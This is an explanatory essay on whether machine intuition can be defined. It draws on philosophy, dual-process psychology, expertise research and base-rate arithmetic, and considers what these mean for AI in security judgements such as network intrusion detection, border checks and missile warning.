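# Machine intuition: whether it can be defined or formalised, and what follows for AI in security judgement

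## What do "intuition" and "security judgement" mean?

Machine intuition is the capacity of a trained computer system to judge a situation from patterns in it, without first writing out or searching through steps of reasoning. The idea became a product in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI introduced the name "System One model" for a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. This capacity would be useful in security, because a busy computer network carries more traffic in a second than an analyst could read in a week, and an officer who receives a missile warning has only minutes. Whether it should be called intuition is a separate question from whether anyone should act on its output, and both questions depend on words that people use loosely.

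### Senses of "intuition"

The Encyclopedia.com entry *Intuition* gives "immediate apprehension" as the broadest definition of intuition. This is vague, because "immediate" may mean without inference, without justification, without symbols or even without thought. In everyday speech an intuition is usually a hunch, which the entry describes as a true belief that the believer neither inferred nor can justify, though ordinary speakers would surely allow false hunches too. Philosophers have taken more interest in immediate knowledge, which is justified even though the person has no inference to report. Someone who recognises a house may only be able to answer "How do you know?" with "I just know", but other people can check that this person sees well, stands in the right place and understands the word "house".

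The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) has a narrower subject: mental states in which a proposition seems true, in the way it seems true that a square cannot have five sides. It excludes a parent's feeling that a child is innocent of a crime, as well as the "intuitions" of experienced nurses and firefighters, who may recognise sepsis in an infant or foresee the course of a fire without consciously weighing evidence. The nursing and firefighting cases are the ones that most resemble security work.

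Some philosophers hold that an intuition is simply a belief, but others object that a person can have one without the other. After working out which statement in a paradox is false, people often find that it still seems true. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two equal lines with fins pointing different ways, one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. A person can therefore have an intuition and decline to accept it. This point carries over to machines, because an operator can likewise decline to act on a machine's output.

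Psychologists and management researchers mostly use "intuition" to mean the expert's kind of judgement. Dane and Pratt (2007), in *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making*, define intuitions as "affectively charged judgments that arise through rapid, nonconscious, and holistic associations". "Affectively charged" means accompanied by feeling, and "holistic" means that the mind matches a whole pattern instead of working through its parts. Adinolfi and Loia (2022), in *Intuition as Emergence*, found that none of the nearly 2,000 works citing this definition were by philosophers. They argue that the holistic element has no place in Descartes, Spinoza or Husserl, for whom intuition grasps its object as it really is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), defines intuitions more plainly as thoughts and preferences that come to mind "quickly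 and without much reflection".

Some of this does not apply to machines. A computer program has no evident feelings to attach to a judgement, and it is unclear what "nonconscious" would exclude in a system that may have no consciousness at all. People and machines could still share intuition in the sense of a judgement that arrives without conscious or stated steps of reasoning. Such a judgement is not necessarily good, since the definition covers both a nurse's correct alarm and a border officer's prejudice. Psychologists tie trustworthy intuition to conditions such as regular surroundings and plenty of feedback.

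### System 1 and System 2

The term "System One" in "System One model" comes from psychology. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman asks readers to look at a photograph of a woman's face and then at the problem 17 × 24. They see at once, without trying, that the woman is angry. But to solve the multiplication, most people have to recall a procedure from school, carry it out in order and remember the partial results until they reach 408.

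Kahneman attributes the quick recognition to System 1, which works automatically and with little or no effort, and the multiplication to System 2, which directs attention to effortful mental work. System 1 covers inborn abilities, such as turning towards a sudden sound, and skills that took years of practice, such as a chess master's ability to spot a strong move. Another of Kahneman's examples is hearing hostility in a voice, which is close to a security judgement.

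In the lecture *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) called the two systems "fictitious characters" with no distinctive location in the brain. He defended the labels by arguing that people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process. Kahneman had taken the terms from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, but Stanovich has since stopped using them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, partly because "System 1" groups together many different systems.

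Writers often describe one kind of thinking as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and the other as slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. Evans and Stanovich argue that these features often occur together but don't have to. They define the difference by working memory, the small store in which a person holds information while using it. Type 2 processes depend on working memory because they involve imagining how things might be otherwise, while Type 1 processes run without it. Evans and Stanovich therefore consider it a fallacy to infer that a Type 1 process produced an answer because the answer was quick. The same caution applies to a computer, whose speed may come more from its chips than from how it reaches an answer.

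Other psychologists would drop the division. Melnikoff and Bargh, in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), report objections that the two-type scheme lacks empirical support and contradicts established findings. Pennycook and colleagues, in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), replied that these objections target assumptions that current theorists have themselves rejected. The two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since neither defends the older view that speed, automaticity and lack of awareness always occur together. Psychologists still dispute whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* (Türkoğlu and Demir, 2026) still lists whether the two form coherent systems as an open question.

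A narrower criticism, which matters more for machines, concerns whether some kinds of answer require deliberation. Suppose a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one 9%, yet many people choose the large tray because it holds more red marbles. The standard explanation is that people compare the numbers of red marbles intuitively but can compare the ratios only by deliberating. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative choices and found no solid grounds for claiming that one kind of answer requires deliberation. If that is right, researchers can't tell from the type of question alone whether a fast process could answer it, so they have to test the process.

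### Neural networks and language models

Most of the machines at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation that runs through layers of small units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the unit outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is another adjustable number and f is the function. A large network has billions of weights.

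The weights come from training rather than from a programmer choosing them by hand. The network processes an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the desired one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many examples, the units come to respond to useful patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model in which early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, and the weights store everything the network has learned from its examples.

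To use the network, an operator enters a new case as a list of numbers. Each layer does its calculation once and passes its result to the next, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability of 0.83 that a photograph shows a weapon. A single-pass judgement is an answer produced by one such run, without any intermediate text or search. The structure of the run is simple, though it may involve billions of multiplications. Easy and hard cases of the same length take about the same amount of computation, and neither produces steps that a person could read.

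A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can produce an answer in one run or over many. In each run, it takes in a text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce longer text, a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If an analyst gives the model a description of some network traffic and asks for one word, "attack" or "harmless", a single run is enough, and the probabilities of the two words can themselves serve as the judgement.

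The analyst can also have the model write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict. The output might first describe traffic to an unfamiliar address, then cover whether a scheduled backup would explain it, and give a verdict several hundred words later. Each run takes the words already written as input, so later steps can build on earlier ones, much as a person working out 17 × 24 on paper builds on partial products. The result is a reasoned judgement, a term that also covers the results of programs that search through possibilities, such as a chess program that tries out lines of play. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that generate intermediate steps have brought particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. These systems need more time and computing power.

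### Three security judgements

A security judgement is a decision, made under uncertainty, about whether something is a threat. Often an opponent wants the decision to go wrong, which sets it apart from most other diagnosis. A radiologist looking for a tumour has no such opponent, but a customs officer may face a smuggler who has studied the border post. Three cases show how much security judgements can differ.

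A computer inside a company might send a large file at three in the morning to an address it has never contacted before. This may be a backup, or a thief copying customer records. Software has to sort enormous numbers of such connections, and people can look at only a few. Blocking a harmless connection interrupts somebody's work, while letting an attack through may give an intruder months inside the network.

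A border officer has perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop a traveller, based on a passport and a few answers. An innocent person who is stopped loses time and dignity, and sometimes liberty, and the same groups may be wrongly stopped again and again. The officer learns something about travellers who are searched, but almost nothing about the rest.

The third judgement is the rarest. Satellites or radar indicate that another country has launched missiles, and officers must decide within minutes whether to believe the warning. Their country could lose its chance to respond if they dismiss a real attack, and they could start a nuclear war by believing a false alarm.

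### Counting hits and errors

The network connection is the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose a company's network carries 100,000 connections in a day, 100 of them belong to attacks, and a detector flags the connections it rates as suspicious. These figures are invented, but a large imbalance between attacks and ordinary connections is typical.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
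| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 98,901 (correct rejections) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A hit is a real threat that the detector flags, a miss is a real threat that it doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Recall is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Although the detector flags only 1% of harmless traffic, an analyst who works through the day's alerts will find about eleven harmless connections for every attack.

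The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that really are threats, which here is 0.1%. If b stands for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If the base rate rose to 10%, the same detector's precision would rise to 91%. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect these differences in precision. At the original base rate, the detector classifies 98.99% of the connections correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

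Many detectors produce a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe equipment for detecting explosives in baggage this way. The readings from bags with explosives overlap with those from bags without them. The operators' choice of threshold sets both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

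In the invented company, a lower threshold might catch 97 attacks instead of 90 but raise the false alarms from 999 to 4,995, so that fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 50, so that about 55% of alerts would be real, but catch only 60 attacks and miss the other 40. The network's weights are the same in all three cases. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught, which the network's scores don't determine.

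The same calculation gives a worse ratio of false alarms to real threats at the border. If one traveller in 100,000 were carrying something dangerous, a system with the detector's original recall and false-alarm rate would stop about 1,100 innocent people for each guilty one. Nobody can do this calculation for the missile warning. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no real cases to count, and any figure for the base rate is a guess.

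## When can trained intuition be trusted, and does security work meet the conditions?

We can count a detector's hits and misses only once we know which cases were threats. Analysts and neural networks need the same knowledge to learn to judge threats. Psychologists have spent decades working out when experience gives people good intuition and when it only makes them confident, and their answer also explains much of why security is hard for trained models.

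### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that an expert's intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way as a child recognises a dog. The child has learned to respond to the features that distinguish dogs from cats, even though the child can't list them.

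Simon also described intuitions as "analyses frozen into habit", a phrase quoted on OUPblog by Eugene Sadler-Smith, who writes about intuition in business. It suggests that experts first reason slowly and later skip the steps, which may be true of a chess player. But the child never reasoned about dogs, and most neural networks have no earlier stage of reasoning either, so the part of Simon's account that applies to machines is recognition.

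Much of the evidence came from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider better moves than weaker players, but about as many or possibly fewer. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the source of this advantage in how players see the board. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked for five seconds at a position with about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master found these hard to make sense of. On nine calmer positions, the master placed 81% of the pieces correctly, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%.

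Chase and Simon also set out boards with the pieces in random places. The master had no advantage on these, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon favoured the explanation that short-term memory holds only about five items, but each of a master's items is a familiar group of four or five pieces. Players put pieces down in quick bursts with longer pauses in between, which fitted this idea. Masters may know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

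The original experiment tested only one master, which is weak evidence for a theory. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, produced results that correlated highly with the original ones, although its masters remembered pieces in larger groups. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts keep some advantage even with random material, which qualifies the original finding on random boards. The original experiment also measured memory, not the quality of moves. Still, most of the master's advantage depended on patterns from real games, and in security an opponent may deliberately avoid familiar patterns.

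### How fire commanders decide

Fire commanders make decisions that look more like security judgements, with lives at risk and often less than a minute to choose. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' firefighting experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted in more than one way. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Nearly half of the deliberate comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought.

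Klein and colleagues summarised the process in their recognition-primed decision model. A commander uses cues such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building to match the scene to a familiar type. The match suggests what should happen next and brings to mind a short queue of usual actions. The commander imagines carrying out these actions one at a time, starting with the most usual, and never ranks them side by side. The commander orders an action if it would work, adapts it if it would nearly work, and otherwise moves on to the next.

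In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. The commander first thought of a standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and the crew. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason and couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. This took him less than a minute. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards he realised that a plain rope would have been better.

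Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", which Klein and colleagues explain as noticing that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit any kind of fire he knew. Noticing that a case fits nothing familiar is a valuable part of expertise, and a simple classifier can't do it. A network that can only divide its probability between "attack" and "harmless" can't signal that a case resembles neither unless its designers add a way to do so.

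This study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. The researchers did not try to measure how often the officers were right, and they relied on the officers' memories of events, a few more than five years old. They did not formally check whether two researchers would classify the same decision the same way. The model of how commanders decide also includes more than intuition, since Kahneman and Klein count the imagined rehearsal as deliberate thinking. A single-pass judgement has no such step. The study is therefore better support for a fast AI model whose proposals get a further check than for one that acts alone.

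### When formulas beat experts

Research on clinicians gave a much less flattering picture of experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with the results of simple formulas for predicting outcomes such as success at college, relapse and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 analysis of 136 such comparisons. The formulas did better in 63 and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

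Inconsistency explains much of this. In a study from 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The test produced 11 scores, x₁ to x₁₁. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weights that made the formula

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

imitate that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. On new cases, the imitations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. A clinician may judge the same scores differently on Monday and on Friday, while the formula always gives them the same weights. A neural network can have this advantage too. If it learned from an analyst's past verdicts, it might outdo the analyst just by being steadier, though it would also repeat any mistake that the analyst makes regularly.

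Experts don't easily notice that their intuition is failing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

### Stable cues and honest feedback

Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment offers stable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who succeed, while Kahneman had studied intuitions that fail. Cues can be stable without making the outcome certain. In poker, skilled players lose many hands but find good bets more often than beginners do. Share prices lack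 such cues, because any public information that predicted a future price would already have moved the current one. A person's confidence doesn't show whether these conditions are met, since a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgement.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. These conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts, although both may work for the same agency. His review placed auditors in both groups. They may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

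Feedback can also mislead. A New York physician in the early 20th century had a reputation for spotting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. His predictions always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) use his story in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* to explain what Robin Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful.

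Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the setting where someone learns, L, matches the setting where they apply the lesson, T, apart from random error. They call it wicked if the two differ systematically. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so L lacks cases that belong to T. If the manager also gives the recruits excellent mentors, they may do well because of the mentors, and the test will look better than it is. More experience may not help with such problems, because every new case has the same bias.

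Machine-learning researchers call much the same problem distribution shift, a change between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. A large training set doesn't protect against it, because a model trained on a million network connections from last year may learn precisely what last year's attacks looked like but miss new ones.

The conditions for trusting people's intuition need some adjustment before they apply to models. Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula can beat people where cues are weak, because it detects faint regularities and uses them consistently, though its accuracy in such cases is limited. A formula also needs a reliable measure of what it is supposed to predict, a body of similar past cases and conditions that won't soon change. Security work often has none of these.

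### Where security withholds the answers

The first obstacle is that real attacks are rare. A fire commander may have fought hundreds of house fires, but an analyst may investigate only a few serious intrusions in a career. Machines have an advantage because a developer can pool attacks from thousands of companies into one training set, which works best when attacks look alike across companies. But harmless traffic differs between companies, so a pattern that would be alarming at a bank may be routine at a university.

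Security analysts often get feedback late, or never. In the months before anyone notices an intruder, the analyst who dismissed the original alert may dismiss thousands of others, with no reason to think the first decision was wrong. A database may record all the dismissed alerts as harmless. A model trained on that database learns which alerts analysts dismiss, which isn't quite the same as learning which connections are safe.

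Border search records can mislead a model because officers don't learn whether the travellers they didn't search were smuggling. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 travellers, including ten smugglers. Officers search a random 90% of group A but only a random 10% of group B. On average, they will find nine smugglers in group A and one in group B. If a developer labels everyone else innocent, a model trained on the results will rate travellers in group A as nine times as likely to smuggle, and officers who follow the model will search group A even more.

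Leaving out the unsearched travellers would fix this example, because 2% of the searched travellers in each group are smugglers. This works only because the officers in the example chose at random within each group. Real officers choose people who look suspicious, often for reasons they don't record. Searching a random sample of all travellers would give less biased answers, but if smugglers are rare, the sample must be large, and almost everyone in it will be innocent.

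### Changing traffic and adapting opponents

Even a perfect set of answers goes out of date. When a company moves its files to a new cloud service or sends its staff to work from home, its harmless traffic changes overnight. An analyst who hears about the change can allow for it immediately, but a model with frozen weights must be given that information in its input or trained again.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite a great deal of published research. Many of the proposed systems learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged whatever deviated from it. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble earlier examples than at finding something new. They also noted that ordinary traffic varies enormously, that good training data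 were scarce and that each error causes an operator a lot of trouble. Models have improved greatly since then, and measurement is needed to show how well they now detect attacks. But unusual traffic is still often harmless, and skilled intruders still try to look ordinary.

Security work differs from firefighting because an attacker can study a detector and adapt to it. Suppose that half of the attackers on the invented company's network switch to a method that its detector catches only 20% of the time. Recall then drops from 90% to 55%, but the number of alerts falls only from 1,089 to 1,054, because most of them were false alarms. The missed attacks produce no alerts, so the staff may not notice the drop in recall.

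Attackers can exploit people's habits too, as smugglers do when they learn which lane has the tired officer. Commercial software has an extra weakness, since many companies may run the same model. An attacker who gets a copy can privately test variations of an attack until one gets through, then use it against every company that runs the model. Nobody can rehearse against a particular analyst in this way. But a developer who discovers the trick can correct every copy at once, while retraining thousands of analysts takes much longer.

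### Behaviour detection at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on officers' judgement of strangers in a large screening programme called SPOT. Officers watched passengers in the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each sign. They sent passengers who scored above a threshold for a search and an informal interview, and called the police if the score was higher still. According to TSA, an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this work at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

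GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, concluded that the available evidence didn't support using these signs to identify dangerous passengers. The auditors drew on four reviews, together covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People in these studies identified deception correctly 54% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. One review found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. Another found that liars in experiments move their hands and feet less, although many people expect them to move more.

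A success rate of 54% would be almost useless at a checkpoint. Suppose an officer flags 54% of dangerous travellers and clears 54% of harmless ones, and that one traveller in 100,000 is dangerous. Only about one in 85,000 flagged travellers would be dangerous, and the officer would flag nearly half of all harmless travellers.

The airport officers also lacked good feedback. A study published by the Department of Homeland Security in 2011 defined success as finding a forged document or a serious prohibited item, or as a passenger's arrest. None of these shows that a passenger planned to attack an aircraft. A 2008 study for the Department of Defense had already criticised this kind of substitution, on the grounds that catching drug smugglers doesn't prove an ability to catch terrorists. Officers who get credit for catching smugglers may well become good at that without getting better at finding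 terrorists.

To fill in some of the missing answers, the Homeland Security study compared passengers whom officers had chosen by their behaviour with 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. Officers found more "high-risk" passengers when they chose by behaviour. But they knew which passengers were the random ones, and some airports joined the study months after others, so GAO considered the result inconclusive. The department disagreed with part of GAO's analysis and rejected its advice to limit funding for the programme.

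Officers may also have interpreted the same behaviour differently. The auditors interviewed 25 officers, 21 of whom called some of the signs subjective, and the rate at which officers referred passengers for screening varied significantly between airports. A computer could probably apply the signs more consistently, but that wouldn't help if the signs are weak evidence of intentions. GAO found more promising early research on unexpected interview questions and on software that combines voice, facial and body movements. Developers of such software would still need to know which passengers had hostile plans, which they can't learn from arrest records.

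### Analysts who get less practice

AI can also change the conditions for learning. In Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity* (2026), Dean De Beer, a co-founder of the security company Command Zero, warns that AI may take away the routine work through which junior analysts become good ones. They learn what normal traffic looks like by sorting large numbers of alerts. If software does the sorting, they may later have to judge the hardest cases without having practised on easier ones.

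De Beer's argument is not backed by measurements, and it depends on how much analysts learn from routine alerts. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, repetition builds skill only if analysts find out whether they were right. An analyst who closes 200 alerts a day and never learns how any of them turned out may mostly gain speed and confidence. In that case, a smaller set of old cases with known outcomes could be better training than a full queue of new ones.

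De Beer also suggests tracking how often analysts overrule the software. A rate of zero could mean that the software is excellent or that its users have stopped questioning it. The second is a danger because people tend to become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. The rate can't be used to tell the two apart unless someone independently checks a sample of cases where the analysts and the software agree.

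### From spam to surprise attack

Spam filtering probably comes closest to meeting the conditions for good intuition. There are huge numbers of examples, and users correct mistakes quickly by marking messages as spam or moving them out of the spam folder. Most single errors do little harm. Spammers change their wording to get past filters, but they usually have to send each new message to many people, so the filter's developers soon get examples of it.

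Known malware is similar. An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does, and once identified, the file can be recognised wherever it turns up again. Close variants often share enough features for a model to recognise them too. A program that an intelligence service has written for a single target is much harder to recognise, because there are no examples from earlier victims. Unfamiliar intrusions and border checks meet the conditions even less well, because many wrong decisions are never discovered.

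Predicting surprise attacks is furthest from meeting the conditions. There are few past cases, they involved different weapons and enemies, and attackers will try to remove or fake the signs that gave warning last time. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on their long-term ones as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Good equipment doesn't make up for these problems. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner.

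A missile-warning model can learn from real examples what a launch looks like to a sensor, because countries fairly often launch rockets to test missiles or put satellites in orbit. But it has no real examples of the start of a large nuclear attack. Exercises can fill some of the gap, and Hogarth and colleagues report that people judged probabilities quite accurately after experiencing simulated outcomes. However, a simulated attack reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do. If the enemy does something else, years of simulated practice may help an officer or a model little more than the chess master's experience helps with randomly placed pieces.

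The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a missile warning in 1983, and he had good reasons to doubt it. But we can't tell from one correct decision how often the same judgement would be right.

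## What would count as intuition in a machine?

Simon held that intuition is nothing more than recognition. By that definition, a neural network that recognises an attack from a pattern of traffic already has intuition. Many philosophers would disagree because they think of an intuition as an experience, and others think it depends on having a living body with something at stake. All of them could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has intuition, because they use the word for different parts of human intuition.

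### Direct judgement from learned patterns

Simon's definition mentions neither feelings nor bodies. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) apply a similar idea to a System One model that their company, AgentBull, released in September 2026. They use "machine intuition" to mean that a model learns how the parts of a situation relate to each other and judges directly from what it has learned. A user gives the model evidence, a question and the possible answers. The evidence might be a web page, and the question might be whether a certain click could be undone.

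The case for this functional view rests on how people recognise intuition in each other. A nurse's colleagues can't inspect what she feels, but they credit her with intuition because she raises the alarm about the right babies, including ones she has never seen before, and can't say how she knew. If a machine did what she does, it would seem arbitrary not to call that intuition because of what the machine is made of.

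Ding and colleagues argue that direct judgement is not only fast but can also draw on a pattern whose features are hard to state one by one. They cite a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler, in which people who had to analyse the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts. Having to explain may shift attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. But the study concerned preferences, and its findings may not apply to spotting an intruder.

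Other engineers define the term more loosely. Johanssen and Wang's *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI* quotes a 2019 definition that covers the automatic use of pattern recognition "or properties from a dataset" to choose an action. That definition would arguably include a program that blocks every address on a list.

### Do language models have intuition?

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun thinks that language models correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), he uses "intuition" to mean understanding without explicit reasoning, whether it comes quickly or slowly. He uses "instinct" to mean a relatively fixed response to something in the surroundings, which people can inherit or learn.

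His main argument is that people get intuition through a great deal of repeated experience, from which they absorb regularities without noticing, and that training exposes a language model to an enormous amount of text in much the same way. An intuition about how angry customers behave, for example, may be spread across millions of sentences by different people, even if no single sentence contains it. As training gradually adjusts the weights, the model becomes able to handle cases that the text never described. Sun adds that people and language models both produce words as they go, passing over unlikely continuations instead of going through every possible one first.

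He also cites studies in which language models showed the same bias as people, tending to judge an argument partly by its content rather than by its logic alone. A shared mistake is better evidence of a similar process than a shared correct answer, which many different processes could produce. However, people who make this mistake also wrote the training text, so a model might reproduce it without using a similar process.

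An obvious objection is that reading about a fire is not the same as standing in one. Sun replies that human experience itself mixes sights, movements and words, which often correspond to each other, so there is no good reason to separate language sharply from the world. This argument is convincing for fraudulent emails, which consist of text, but less convincing for the heat and quiet that alarmed the fire officer.

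Sun doesn't claim that intuition is all a mind needs, and in 2024 he thought that language models could plan and reason explicitly only to a limited extent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in his Nobel lecture, as quoted in *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. Models that write out intermediate steps have since made great progress in mathematics and coding, so this contrast now applies more to single-pass answers than to language models in general.

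### Intuition as experience

The philosopher George Bealer holds that an intuition is a real conscious episode in which something seems true. His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is one of de Morgan's laws of logic, according to which denying "A or B" amounts to denying A and denying B. He observes that the law often seems neither true nor false at first, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. If he is right about what an intuition is, a system without consciousness has none, however accurate its answers are.

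Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, supports this kind of view by comparing intuition with perception. He borrows the philosopher John Foster's example of a blindfolded clairvoyant who directs his attention at a wall and learns that it is red, without working it out or being told. The clairvoyant has the same information as a person looking at the wall, but not the impression that the colour is right there in front of him. Chudnoff argues that intuitions about abstract matters involve a similar impression, which a mere judgement can lack. If he is right, a single-pass judgement isn't enough for intuition, because at best it only arrives at the truth directly.

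*The Intellectual Given* (Bengson, 2015) also distinguishes an intuition from an inclination to believe something. Bengson imagines a Professor Smith, whose theory of the mind implies that a physical copy of a conscious person must also be conscious. An unconscious copy still strikes her as possible, but she trusts her theory so firmly that she isn't even tempted to believe it is, so she has the intuition without the inclination. His Dr Jones has read decisive evidence against his own theory of why a species of locust disappeared. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to it because he wants to be right, which is an inclination without an intuition. A detector's output of 0.83 for "attack" looks more like an inclination. On Bengson's account, raising it to 0.99 would bring the detector no closer to having an intuition.

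Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says he is aware of no such special states in himself, only a conscious inclination to believe. Woods's doctoral thesis accepts that the states exist but classes them with what psychologists call epistemic feelings, which arise when the mind monitors its own processing, for example how smoothly it is running. Engineers could build part of this into a machine. A program could check how far a new case lies from its training examples and lower its confidence as the distance grows. This would serve part of the function of unease without the program feeling anything.

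The experiential view may also exclude human analysts' hunches. Bengson distinguishes intuitions from hunches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside experts' judgements about fires and sick infants. By this standard, an analyst's sense that something is wrong with the traffic isn't an intuition, so the standard can't show that analysts have an intuition for attacks that machines lack. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen think that many philosophical intuitions are themselves more like hunches, twinges and murky feelings. On their view, the analyst's unease might count as an intuition, but a machine would still have to feel something to have one.

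Whether any machine feels anything is also disputed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that language models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they are conscious. No experiment has settled the question. A model can produce the sentence "something feels wrong here", but its training text contains many such sentences, so the output is weak evidence of a feeling.

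### Bodies and know-how

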